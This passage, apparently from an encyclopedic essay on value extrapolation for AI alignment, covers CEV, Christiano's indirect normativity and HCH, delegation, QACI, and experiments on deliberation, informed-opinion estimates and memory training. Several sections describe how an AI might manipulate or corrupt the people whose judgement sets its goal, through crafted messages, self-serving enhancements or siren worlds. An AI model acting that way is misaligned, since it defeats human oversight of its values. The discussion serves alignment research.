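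The condition removes one motive for changing people's values without separating values from reasoning, because the present Will judges with all his biases intact. Relying on the present Will is also its weakness, because it leaves the AI with Bensinger's dilemma. If the AI enhances Will so that he can understand a future, the enhanced Will rates it, and the AI could choose whichever enhancement made its plans look best. The AI could also use the images and sound to steer an unmodified Will, though letting him choose where to look limits this.

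Hibbard proposed that the AI regularly relearn people's values as they change, asking whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. Relearning would be a fixed part of the design, so the AI would not do it to raise its score. However, once the new values are in use, a change that the AI caused for some other reason counts as much as one that people reached by themselves. The condition stops the AI from raising its score under today's values by altering people, but it does not identify which changes tomorrow's values ought to include.

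Armstrong and Mindermann found that a rule against overriding people's values is hard to state even when the AI knows what those values are. In an appendix, they defined overriding someone's values as putting them in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. By this definition, an AI that leaves an irrational person alone is also overriding their values, because it could have made them more rational. An AI that aimed only to satisfy the person's values would therefore do better by taking control of their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that their framework does not yet represent mental integrity or self-determination, so it cannot count losing control as a harm in itself unless the person already values having control.

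## Proposed procedures and how they try to keep the person intact

Nobody has a reliable way to separate a person's values from their reasoning, so people who design extrapolation procedures have mostly tried to limit how much the person changes. In CEV, a wish counts for less if it comes from a version of the person who has changed a great deal. In the other main proposals, the person keeps an ordinary mind, at least at first, and gets tools, time or helpers.

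| Procedure | Who answers | What the procedure adds | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | Extrapolated versions of everyone | Knowledge, thinking power, personal growth, contact with others | Wishes on which people agree |
| Unlimited computer (2012) | A model of one person's brain | An ideal computer and as much time as the person wants | A number for the AI to maximize |
| Humans consulting HCH | Many copies of one person | Helpers who each answer part of a question | An answer to the original question |
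| Delegation (2021) | A chain of people in possible futures | Ordinary experience under an AI's protection | A judgement of how good a future is |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | One person during a short stretch of real life | New questions and notes from other stretches | A goal for the AI |

### Spread, muddle and distance

In CEV, the weight given to a wish depends on three measures that Yudkowsky called distance, spread and muddle. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person's present self.

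Spread is how unpredictable a wish is. An AI might predict that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, or it might only be able to put the odds at 30%, because the outcome depends on chance, on facts the AI lacks, or on a calculation too hard for it to do. Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wish is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.

Spread and muddle, like distance, weaken a positive instruction faster than they weaken a warning. When people's wishes are combined, a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Where spread is high because people have not yet decided, the AI should keep their options open. Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can reduce or increase spread. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move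 to Australia. But if they are unsure what kind of person to become, that one uncertainty could affect millions of later decisions.

These measures would detect an enhancement that made people erratic, but they could miss a consistent side effect. Suppose an enlarged memory makes every simulated person lose interest in their friends. The AI can predict the change with confidence, so spread is low. The enhanced people are calm and consistent about it, so muddle is low, and because they all agree, the wish is coherent. Distance might count against it, but not if the enhanced Will can explain it persuasively to the actual Will.

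Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspected that people who routinely modified their own minds would regard Fred's regret over his hatred much as people now regard his regret over choosing the wrong box. He called all three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with more elegant principles.

As another safeguard in CEV, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people growing up together, because other people help to make us nicer. He did not want it to work out who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The extrapolated people could still decide that some social influences should not count, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show.

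### One person and an unlimited computer

Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a way of working out its goal when nobody can write the goal down. *Indirect decision theory* contains a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

To use this as a machine's goal, someone has to specify the process exactly. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, did this using a model of a single human brain. His procedure has four steps:

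1. The operators collect data about one person's brain and define the simulated person as a model that explains the data.
2. They define a simulated environment in which this person can use an ideal computer, with unlimited memory and no limit on how long a program may run.
3. The person thinks, writes programs and does whatever else seems useful, for as long as they like.
4. The person finally produces a number, and the AI in the real world acts to make that number as large as possible.

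The person expresses their values as a single number, but they decide how to calculate it. They might write a program that simulates the outside world, including the AI, and returns a high number only if the AI has treated people well. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion he opened with a summary of the procedure, Christiano suggested that the simulated person could even encourage the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

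The AI does not have to run these procedures. A critical blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but very hard to compute. An AI can still draw conclusions about a result it cannot compute. If it can reason as well as we can, it should realize that almost any human would object to torture, and so avoid torturing people from the start.

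One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* doubted that an AI could always draw such conclusions. Suppose the operators replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but can be reversed only by an impossibly long search. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still know that this person opposes torture, but the AI could not learn that from the definition. Christiano replied that the AI could use humans' models of one another, or ask people. The commenter wondered what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally.

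The procedure at first enhances the simulated person's surroundings and leaves their brain alone. The person may later use the computer to copy themselves or design altered minds, but that is their decision, so the operator doesn't have to choose which mental capacities to add. The simulated person then faces Bensinger's dilemma. They have better tools for studying an enhancement than anyone outside the simulation, but they still have to judge it with an ordinary mind.

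Christiano claimed only that the procedure was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. He also thought a precise proposal would let people make concrete objections, which they did.

### What the setting could do to the person

A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The prisoner might grow resentful, develop a mental illness after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated prisoner would react the same way. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change their values, and a plan to end the simulation once they answered would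 make them dwell on their approaching death.

Christiano replied that the person would have far more freedom than a prisoner. With unlimited computing power, they would probably build themselves an extremely pleasant place to work early on. They could also create a community of copies of themselves, simulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth.

This would relieve the loneliness, but the person has to do it alone, at the very start. Another participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* thought that creating these people, organizing a productive society and keeping everyone's values from drifting was far too hard for one person. The result could also depend heavily on small early choices about the environment. Designing a world in such detail might itself change someone's character, as an untested psychedelic drug might.

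Unlimited power brings temptations too. Someone might innocently create an attractive companion, spend more and more time on pleasure, and put off the moral question forever. A mistake could also ruin the procedure without changing the person's values. If the person started a program that never ends, the procedure would never produce a number. Christiano suggested a safeguard that would stop ordinary programs after, say, a million years, but he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long programs eventually, so the safeguard could not apply to every program.

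Christiano pointed out that the setting itself could change someone, because anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer will soon realize that they are in a hypothetical situation. He expected this discovery to change his own view of how much hypothetical people matter. Such a change is hard to classify, because the simulated person would be reasoning well from true evidence that the actual person will never have. Another commenter warned that if people's real values are largely selfish, simulated people who make this discovery might direct the AI to serve them and neglect the biological humans outside.

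The outside AI might also influence the simulated person to choose a calculation that is easy to maximize, because its goal is a large number. One reply in *formalizing value extrapolation* was that the simulation should take no input and that the people inside should not run the AI until they know how to study it safely. Taking no input blocks direct messages, but the people may still need to predict the AI to calculate a useful number, so this protection depends largely on when they decide they are ready.

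Ordinary surroundings also shape people's values. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggested that people's fundamental norms leave many of their moral views unsettled, and that the status games they play do much to settle those views. If so, removing someone from those games also changes that person. A community of copies would probably develop its own status games.

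### How accurate the model has to be

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in the brain model is also an ethical decision. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which might be a reason to leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may help make people empathetic. The author also thinks best on a walk or face down on a couch, so even the simulated person's body could affect their conclusions. The operator has to settle these questions before the simulated person can offer an opinion.

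The author raises the same problem about how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about whether a simulated philosopher should stop after 100 years or 500. Christiano would let the deliberation continue until we can expect it to have settled. This avoids choosing an arbitrary stopping point, but a person's views may also stabilize because the setting has made their thinking rigid.

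Another objection is that minds are fragile. Flipping a few random bits in a computer will not make it do anything good, and a slightly wrong model of a brain might likewise have values unlike those of the original. Christiano thought this sensitivity would make it easier to specify a person, because if small errors lead to bad predictions, observing the real person will quickly rule out the wrong models.

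That is a good reply for errors that affect ordinary behaviour. But the operators can observe the real person only in ordinary life, and the procedure puts the model in a situation no human has experienced. Two models might give the same answers in every available test yet disagree after fifty simulated years with an unlimited computer.

Small errors matter more when a powerful machine acts on the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure that roughly tracks a goal stops tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure. The author considers the possibility that the right values stand out so clearly that almost anyone who thinks for long enough will find them, but does not want the future to depend on that.

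Christiano also suggested using a rough description of a person only to give an indirect instruction, such as asking people what they want when the time comes. The description may be good enough for that, even though it cannot be relied on to capture the person's values. Errors in its details then matter less, though the people may still have changed by the time the AI asks them.

### Leaving problems to wiser selves

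Defenders of Christiano's approach often answer objections by saying that the simulated person could deal with them. Armstrong argued that this is not enough for a definition of human values. We can already describe ways the procedure might fail. Social pressures among the simulated people could go badly, or the ideal environment could twist them. They might also choose what Armstrong calls a siren world, a future that seems wonderful because an AI has selected it for how good it looks. If we can recognize these results as failures, we must mean something by "our values" other than whatever the procedure produces. A better theory of values might let designers build an automatic check for such failures into the definition.

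One defender replied that the people inside the simulation can think about these failures too. They could isolate part of the process, watch it from outside, and correct what goes wrong, which would prevent any failure they could anticipate.

Armstrong thought this reply could be used against almost any objection, since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems but did not trust other people to think of them, even in ideal conditions. They might also think of them too late, after altering themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone noticed the problems, but would also increase the risk from bad social dynamics.

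His point about timing is particularly relevant to contamination. If Will hears about a corrupting influence before he meets it, he can take precautions. If he hears about it afterward, he has to judge the warning when the influence has already changed him. Another participant suggested a compromise: people would do enough thinking in advance to give the simulated people a critical set of considerations, and the simulated people could work out the rest without a complete theory of human values.

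Someone else asked why we would be better placed to solve the problem than the simulated people. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on ourselves much better than the pressures on them, and that we agree with our own values more than with those they might come to have. He therefore wanted to settle questions about values early and leave technical questions to the simulated people. The first reason seems sound, but the second is weaker, because Americans in 1800 could have said the same about Americans in 2000.

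### Many copies who each think briefly

Christiano's later proposal, humans consulting HCH, avoids putting anyone through centuries of deliberation. HCH stands for the whole phrase, because the definition refers to itself. A simulated person has a short time, say an hour, to answer a question. They can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who have the same amount of time and can consult further copies. No one's brain changes, and each copy stops before it has time to become lonely or bored.

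If each copy consults five others and the process continues for ten levels below the first person, about 12.2 million copies together do nearly 1,400 years of thinking, although none of them thinks for more than an hour. Christiano hoped to train an AI to give the answers that such a group would give, and did not expect anyone to run all these copies.

HCH develops Pearson's idea that many versions of him could each study part of a future he cannot grasp. The original person has to combine the parts, but can ask other copies to compare and summarize them. This works well if a short summary contains everything that matters, but less well if a judgement depends on years of immersion in a subject, as Rosati and Sobel thought some judgements about lives do.

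The copies might still corrupt one another through the questions and answers they exchange. In a discussion of Christiano's work, one defender outlined an argument that they would not:

1. Start with questions that reach the system from the ordinary world, and show that these are very unlikely to change the person's values within an hour.
2. Show that a person whose values are intact will not deliberately turn a harmless question into a corrupting one.
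3. Guard against accidents, for instance by running the process many times with small random variations and taking a vote.
4. Conclude that no copy receives a corrupting question, however many levels there are.

The defender thought this argument clearly works for subjects such as Go or mathematical conjectures, because no Go problem corrupts the person who studies it. It might also work for most short texts. The defender guessed that a single page from the ordinary world would almost never corrupt someone's values in an hour, provided no other powerful reasoner had written it.

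A critic replied that a model of the person and a fairly crude search for effective wording might be enough to write a corrupting page, without a powerful reasoner. The simulation is such a model, and an AI that can test messages on it could steer the person in the ways described earlier.

The critic also worried about mistakes that begin inside the system. The copies have to share information to do the work of someone who thinks for years, so if one of them has a mistaken philosophical epiphany, it can pass the idea to the others. Voting would remove the error if it arose by chance, but not if the person tends to find the argument convincing. If a bad argument persuades any one copy 10% of the time, a majority of 101 independent copies will almost never accept it. If it persuades a copy 60% of the time, a majority will accept it about 98% of the time, so voting makes the problem worse.

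Using the system repeatedly creates another risk. Its first answer changes the world that later questions come from, so we can no longer assume those questions are ordinary. Someone could also submit many innocent-looking questions and use the answers to write a page that corrupts the copies. The defender accepted these objections as reasonable, found this one especially interesting, and had no good response.

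The operators could make every message extremely short to leave little room for manipulation. But a copy who saw only a few words at a time would work almost like a computer chip and could contribute little of the human judgement the operators wanted.

The critic compared the search for a safe version to the history of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The earliest deployed systems all turned out to be breakable, and it took decades to define security well enough to build better ones. Concepts such as corruption and values are harder to define than security, and harder to run experiments on. The critic thought CEV had the same problem and that Christiano had acknowledged it more openly than almost anyone else.

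### Delegation to people in the real world

In 2021, Christiano proposed a new version of indirect normativity as part of his work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. This version relies on people who keep living in the real world while an AI protects them and gathers resources they may need later.

If Will cannot judge a plan the AI is considering, he can delegate the judgement to someone he expects to judge better, such as himself after another month of ordinary life. That later Will can delegate again. The AI predicts how this chain would continue if it carried out the plan, and what the people at the end would want for their own future. The plan scores well if it leaves the AI able to give them what they want; otherwise, the AI looks for a better plan.

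Christiano's main concern about his 2012 procedure was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser concern was that hypothetical humans very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours. He said he was scared of relying on "very alien humans". Ideally, the people in the new scheme would be indistinguishable from those who will actually exist, so nobody would conclude that they were hypothetical people with the job of choosing an AI's goal.

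This removes the strangest features of the 2012 setting. Will keeps his friends, job and body, and the enhancement consists of ordinary experience and whatever learning he chooses. The scheme does not begin with more radical methods but allows them, since he could delegate to a digital process that predicts hypothetical people.

Values can still drift along the chain, since it is a form of stepwise endorsement. A critic also pointed out that the people at the end of the chain might live in a very unlikely future, which an AI would have no practical need to understand. The critic asked how the AI would get an opinion about the present from someone busy with their own life. If it copied that person into a virtual room and explained the situation, the copy would again know that it was in a simulation.

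Christiano hoped to avoid this by asking people only what they want their own future to look like. But he conceded that the strong form of the idea probably cannot work. People may become wise enough to see that the AI did something bad in their past, but keep quiet because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different plan and they would never exist. They might also look for signs that a possible future is theirs and favour it for that reason. He thought that if people regret their own early deliberation, that is a problem for any approach.

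### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a procedure that also uses a real person but is based on what they would have done in a slightly different past. In a question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, a person receives a file containing a question, works for a fixed period, and saves a file containing an answer. The question they actually receive can be random data, because its purpose is to mark a place where a different question could have appeared.

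The AI's goal contains a mathematical description that locates both files in a model of the world. The AI can then consider what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else. It can therefore use one day in a person's life as a method for answering any question that fits in the file.

One day is too short to work out what an AI should do, but the person's answer can include notes for another one-day interval. In effect, the same person can work for many days, even though only one real day took place. A chain of 10,000 intervals would contain about 27 years of work. The person begins each interval in the same physical and mental state, so fatigue and loneliness do not build up. The chain eventually produces a goal for the AI.

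QACI has an advantage over the 2012 procedure because the operators do not have to build a brain model or an artificial environment. The AI starts with an actual person in an actual room. But someone who opens a file expecting random data and finds a long letter from themselves will realize that they are probably in a counterfactual. That knowledge might affect them as it would affect the person with the unlimited computer.

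The notes can also carry corruption between intervals, as messages can in HCH. An obsession that began in one interval could grow over the next hundred, even though the person's brain is reset for each one. Operators could reduce this risk by having the person review the notes in some intervals without knowing what they had concluded in the others. The mathematical description of the files must also be right. If it picks out the wrong event in the world, the AI could take its goal from a process that has nothing to do with the person.

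### Fixed constraints above extrapolated wishes

Some critics would rather not rely on extrapolation at all. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* thought living people should work out what an AI ought to do, and compared handing the work to simulated people to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. Christiano favored delegating because people face a threat of catastrophe. He wanted them to concentrate on surviving and leave as much philosophy as possible to someone with more time.

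Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that certain fixed constraints should override people's wishes, including extrapolated ones. They want developers to train AI to solve the user's actual problem while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful, and to decline if it cannot help without breaking one of these constraints. Within these limits, the AI should adapt to people's values on questions with no plainly correct answer, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

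Kazeev and Phan object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because whatever idealized humanity would want counts as correct. Their example is benevolent deception. Inflated confidence in a treatment helps patients stick to it, and overstatement can motivate someone to train for a marathon. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of such deception, while an AI with a fixed honesty constraint would not, no matter what the extrapolation showed.

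This gives some protection against contamination, because even an enhancement that stopped Will from minding lies would not make a false statement true. Kazeev and Phan would test an AI's accuracy with measures such as forecasting scores, its competence by the results of its advice, and its honesty by comparing the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities. An operator can run these tests without deciding which version of Will speaks for him.

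Much of Kazeev and Phan's evidence concerns what people want now. People reward chatbots more consistently for agreeing with them than for correcting them. Kazeev and Phan also cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary. A defender of CEV can accept all this, because mistaken and harmful preferences are a reason to extrapolate. Kazeev and Phan themselves recommend research in which an AI learns what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences, which is a modest form of value extrapolation.

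Kazeev and Phan justify the constraints without relying on anyone's improved wishes, on the grounds that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any set of goals. A defender of extrapolation would reply that these also help people achieve bad goals, and don't settle which goals an AI should support. Kazeev and Phan leave much of that question to people's existing values, which may need improving even when they break no constraint.

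A defender would also ask who may revise the constraints. The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example might have thought their own constraints beyond dispute. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the constraints with the reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. That makes the constraints less permanent, but somebody has to decide which challenges succeed. A defender could argue that if the decision should belong to people who know more and reason better, extrapolation is still needed to find out what they would decide.

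An AI could combine the approaches by extrapolating people's wishes and refusing any that break a constraint. A fixed constraint would work like one of CEV's warnings, except that no later self could cancel it. The constraint would stop the enhanced Will from using the AI to lie to his friends, but if he had stopped caring about them, the AI could still help him end the friendships honestly and legally.

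## Experiments on people who learn more, think longer or think differently

Researchers can't yet enlarge Will's memory and see whether he still cares about his friends, but they have changed real people in smaller ways by giving them information, training their memory, altering their brain chemistry or arguing with them. Some of these interventions changed people's preferences a lot, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's terminal values.

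### Measuring a change in terminal values

Most experiments record opinions about policies or choices between rewards, and both depend on beliefs as well as values. Suppose Ana rates a rise in the minimum wage by adding 2 points for every household she expects it to lift out of poverty and subtracting 3 for every shop she expects it to close. She expects six households to benefit and two shops to close, so her score is 12 − 6 = 6. After a weekend of study, her score is 0. Her beliefs may have changed, so that she now expects four shops to close. Or her values may have changed, so that she still expects two shops to close but subtracts 6 points for each. Either change gives 12 − 12 = 0.

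A researcher could tell these explanations apart by asking Ana both times how many households and shops she had in mind. But Ana probably cares about shops partly for the sake of their owners. If she has learned that owners who go out of business often lose their homes, the larger penalty comes from that new belief rather than a change in her terminal values. The researcher would then also need to ask about the owners' homes. Nobody knows when such a list of questions is complete, so an apparent change in values may come from a belief that nobody measured.

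Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by fixing the consequences. They can describe a case in which one death is certain to save five people, or let participants choose between real sums of money. Participants may still doubt the story or add details of their own. Researchers can also ask people directly how much they care about something, but someone who rates their loyalty at 8 one year and 6 the next may be just as loyal but have a stricter idea of what loyalty requires.

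### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative polls give people more information and more time to think, without changing their abilities. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a large one, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing materials, and a moderator led each group of about 13 people.

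Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event, in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but received no materials and joined no discussions. Its answers barely changed. Some of the largest shifts among the participants were these:

| Proposal | Group | Support before | Support after |
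|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized between the parties. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of these. Compared with the control group, the change was statistically significant on 20, counting the trade agreement, which both parties ended up supporting. Deliberation did not always produce compromise. For example, both parties became less keen on expanding oil and gas production, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

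The most extreme participants moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. Careless answers alone would produce some movement in that direction, because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can move only one way. But the movement remained significant when Fishkin and colleagues compared these participants with people in the control group, so carelessness does not explain all of it.

Some of the changes look like changes in beliefs about means. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals worried about the national debt, and some thought a single minimum wage ignored differences between regions. They could have had these worries while caring about poor people as much as ever. The shift on immigration is harder to interpret. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their perspectives into the discussion. Larry Diamond, who co-authored the study, said participants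 developed empathy as they got to know one another. Someone who hears how a deportation affected a family learns about deportation and may also start to care more about such families.

The questionnaires cannot separate these effects because they covered policies, knowledge and feelings toward the parties, but not what participants valued for its own sake. Members of each party came to feel warmer toward the other party, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans on a feeling thermometer scale. This seems closer to a change in values, but people might also like their opponents more because they have corrected mistaken beliefs about them.

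Information alone may have had little to do with the results. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately. Receiving information without discussing it, which an operator might regard as the mildest enhancement, led to little or no change of opinion. CEV includes a version of discussion, since Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated people to grow up together. An operator's choice of who a simulated person talks to could therefore matter as much as the facts.

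It is also unclear how long the new opinions lasted. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded, but that participants' voting intentions differed dramatically from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd's teaching page *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". But the research team emphasized in the magazine Persuasion that participants voted in 2020 overwhelmingly in line with the preferences they held after deliberating. The team also reported similar results from later projects on climate change and democratic reform. These replications are useful, but the same team ran them.

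If a participant's opinion reverts after a few months at home, an extrapolator has to decide which opinion to use. The opinion formed in Dallas came from better information and more careful thought. But it may have depended on a friendly discussion with a moderator, and the opinion at home may be the one the person can maintain in everyday life.

### Estimating what informed voters would want

The political scientist Scott Althaus used the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies to estimate what Americans would think if they knew more. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) compared the opinions respondents gave with the simulated opinions of a "fully informed" public.

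*The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus, 2010) traces the question behind this work to Karl Marx, who thought that false consciousness distracted workers from their material interests. Marx and Edmund Burke treated a group's interests as objective, whatever its members said they wanted. A simulation of informed opinion does not need such a theory, because it takes its answers from members of the same group who know more.

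In the simulation, the researcher uses regression to estimate how people's opinions vary with their political knowledge and with characteristics such as income, sex and education. The relationship between knowledge and opinion may differ from group to group. The researcher then gives everyone the highest knowledge score, leaves their other characteristics as they were, and uses the regression to predict what they would say.

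Here is an invented example. A town plans to build a tram, and half its residents own their homes while the other half rent. A quiz about the plan gives each resident a score K between 0 and 1. The researcher fits a line to each group's answers:

Owners: support = 0.60 − 0.20K

Renters: support = 0.40 + 0.50K

| | Owners | Renters | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
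| Support in the survey | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Predicted support if everyone scored 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The survey suggests the town is nearly evenly divided, but the simulation suggests that 65% would support the tram if everyone understood the plan. This is mainly because renters know less about the plan, and the renters who know most like it best.

The regression gives uninformed renters the opinions of informed renters without anyone in the town having learned anything, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose most informed renters have no car, so they read about the tram and like it because they need it. Suppose also that knowledge by itself would raise a renter's support by only 0.10 as their score went from 0 to 1. If everyone in town then learned enough to score 1, support among renters would rise only from 60% to 66%. With homeowners at the predicted 40%, support in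 the whole town would be 53%. Nearly all of the predicted change would come from giving car owners the opinions of people without cars.

The researcher could add car ownership to the regression, but the survey will always leave out some characteristics. People who follow politics closely may be more patient, more anxious or more concerned about fairness than others with the same income and education. If their terminal values also differ, the difference will appear in the regression as an effect of knowledge. The regression therefore cannot separate a change in beliefs from a change in values, and some of the estimated change may be a difference between people rather than a change in any one person.

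Althaus found that differences in knowledge can significantly distort collective opinion. The public may appear more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. That the shifts go both ways is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the method does not simply move everyone toward one political party, but it does not show how much of each shift comes from knowledge. In *The Structure and Causes of Information Effects* (2010), Althaus called it something of a mystery how such effects arise, given that each person has a fixed amount of knowledge when they answer.

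An experiment can give people the knowledge they lack. Fishkin's evidence that information alone barely changes opinions suggests that the regression may attribute to knowledge some effects of other traits that knowledgeable people share. The comparison is not decisive, because a briefing booklet teaches far less than years of following politics. Still, anyone who used a population's data to predict what an informed Will would want would face the same problem, because the prediction might describe a well-informed man who resembles Will rather than Will himself.

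### Memory training and patience

An enlarged memory is the standard example of a change in capacities, and psychologists have tested whether a modest improvement in memory affects how people value the future. Most people prefer a small reward now to a slightly larger one later, a tendency known as delay discounting. A common formula for the present value V of a delayed reward is

V = A/(1 + kD),

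where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means less patience. For someone with k = 0.015, $40 is worth $20 today if it arrives in about 67 days. If k fell by half, they would be willing to wait about 133 days for it.

In *Remember the future* (2011), Warren Bickel and colleagues reported on 27 adults in treatment for stimulant use. Some trained their working memory, which holds and manipulates information over a few seconds. *The Effects of Financial Education on Impulsive Decision Making* gives the length of the training as 4 to 15 sessions. The control group used the same programs but saw the answers, so they had nothing to remember. According to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM, each control participant's pay depended on how well a member of the trained group had done, so that money would not explain any difference between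 the groups.

Discount rates fell significantly in the trained group but not in the control group. Taken at face value, this matters for value extrapolation because a change in a mental capacity seemed to make participants care more about the future, even though nobody had argued for patience or taught them anything about money. However, the sample was very small, and the training had no effect on the study's other cognitive tests.

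The closest attempt to repeat the study did not find the effect. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of working memory training* describes 56 methadone patients, half of whom did 25 sessions of training while the rest did a control version. The trained patients improved on two of four measures of working memory and later used drugs less often than the control group, but their discounting did not change significantly, whether the rewards were hypothetical or real. Renda, Stein and Madden ran a similar experiment with 38 rats. Training improved the rats' memory but did not change their discounting.

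Kable, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *No Effect of Commercial Cognitive Training on Brain Activity, Choice Behavior*, ran a larger trial with 128 healthy young adults. For ten weeks, half used Lumosity, a commercial programme of brain-training games, and half played ordinary video games. Before and after the training, all of them chose between $20 today and larger sums later. The trial detected no difference between the groups in how their discount rates changed. The 95% confidence interval included relative differences of up to about a third, so the trial cannot exclude a modest effect.

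This trial differed from Bickel's study in that the participants were not recovering from addiction and only about 27% of the games targeted working memory. More importantly, Lumosity did not improve general cognitive performance. Users got better at the games, but on standard tests they improved no more than the video game players or a separate group who took the tests repeatedly without any training. Lumosity did not make people more patient, but the trial is weak evidence about whether a better memory would, because nobody's memory clearly improved beyond what practice on the tests would produce.

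This problem affects much of the research. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved performance on other memory tasks immediately afterwards, but did not improve less closely related abilities such as reasoning. The methadone study is therefore more informative than the larger trial, because its participants improved on some memory measures while their discounting stayed the same.

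Kable and colleagues also found that, before any training, people with more accurate working memory tended to discount less. The correlation was −0.27, so memory accounts for about 7% of the variation in discounting. The trials give no good reason to believe that giving everyone an excellent memory would make them more patient, though an analyst who used Althaus's method might predict this. Perhaps something else, such as schooling, affects both memory and patience.

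Experiments that temporarily burden people's memory seem to support a causal link. *The Effects of Financial Education on Impulsive Decision Making* cites experiments in which people chose more impulsively while doing a demanding memory task. *Working Memory Depletion Affects Intertemporal Choice Among Internet Addicts and Healthy Controls* also found greater discounting under a heavier memory load, both in people with an internet addiction and in people without one. But distracted people may just choose more randomly. In the formula used earlier for choosing between cake and salad, b measures how closely choices follow values, and D is the difference in how much someone values the two options. If someone chooses the later reward 80% of the time, bD is 1.386. If distraction halves b, that probability falls to 67%, and the person looks less patient even though D hasn't changed.

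### What a discount rate measures

Even if memory training reliably reduced discounting, it might not change terminal values. Someone may take $20 today because they doubt the experimenter will pay them next month, or because they have a bill due on Friday. A better memory could also help them keep both options in mind, so that they choose more consistently with what they already want.

Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reviewed 98 studies and concluded that discounting depends heavily on context. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary, *Long shots into the future*, about a quarter of the training studies found a reduction in discounting. In one that did, with 317 people, those who took a course in financial education discounted less afterwards, while those who studied abnormal psychology did not change.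 Financial education could easily change people's beliefs about what a delayed reward would do for them, so this looks at least partly like a change in beliefs about means.

Other results suggest that people may not have one general level of patience to change. In two studies in the review, with 102 and 348 participants, people who learned to pay closer attention while eating then discounted future food less, but they discounted future money as much as before. An operator who wanted to preserve Will's patience would have to decide whether that meant his patience about money, meals or something else.

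Scholten and colleagues thought that encouraging people to think about the future was the most promising approach. In some experiments, people became more patient when reminded of positive events they expected in their own lives. This resembles Sidgwick's requirement that a person should foresee emotionally as well as intellectually what the future will be like. Picturing next month's holiday might correct a failure of imagination without changing any terminal value. But the reminders were selected to be pleasant, and an equally accurate reminder of next month's funeral might have a different effect.

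Taking the same test twice can also change a person's answers. *Exploring the impacts of implicit context association and arithmetic booster* reports two experiments with 216 healthy young adults in which tasks meant to reduce impulsivity had inconsistent effects, while repeating the choices had a significant effect. Without a control group, researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of the tasks. An operator who repeatedly questioned a simulated Will would also need a control, such as a copy who answered the same questions without the enhancement.

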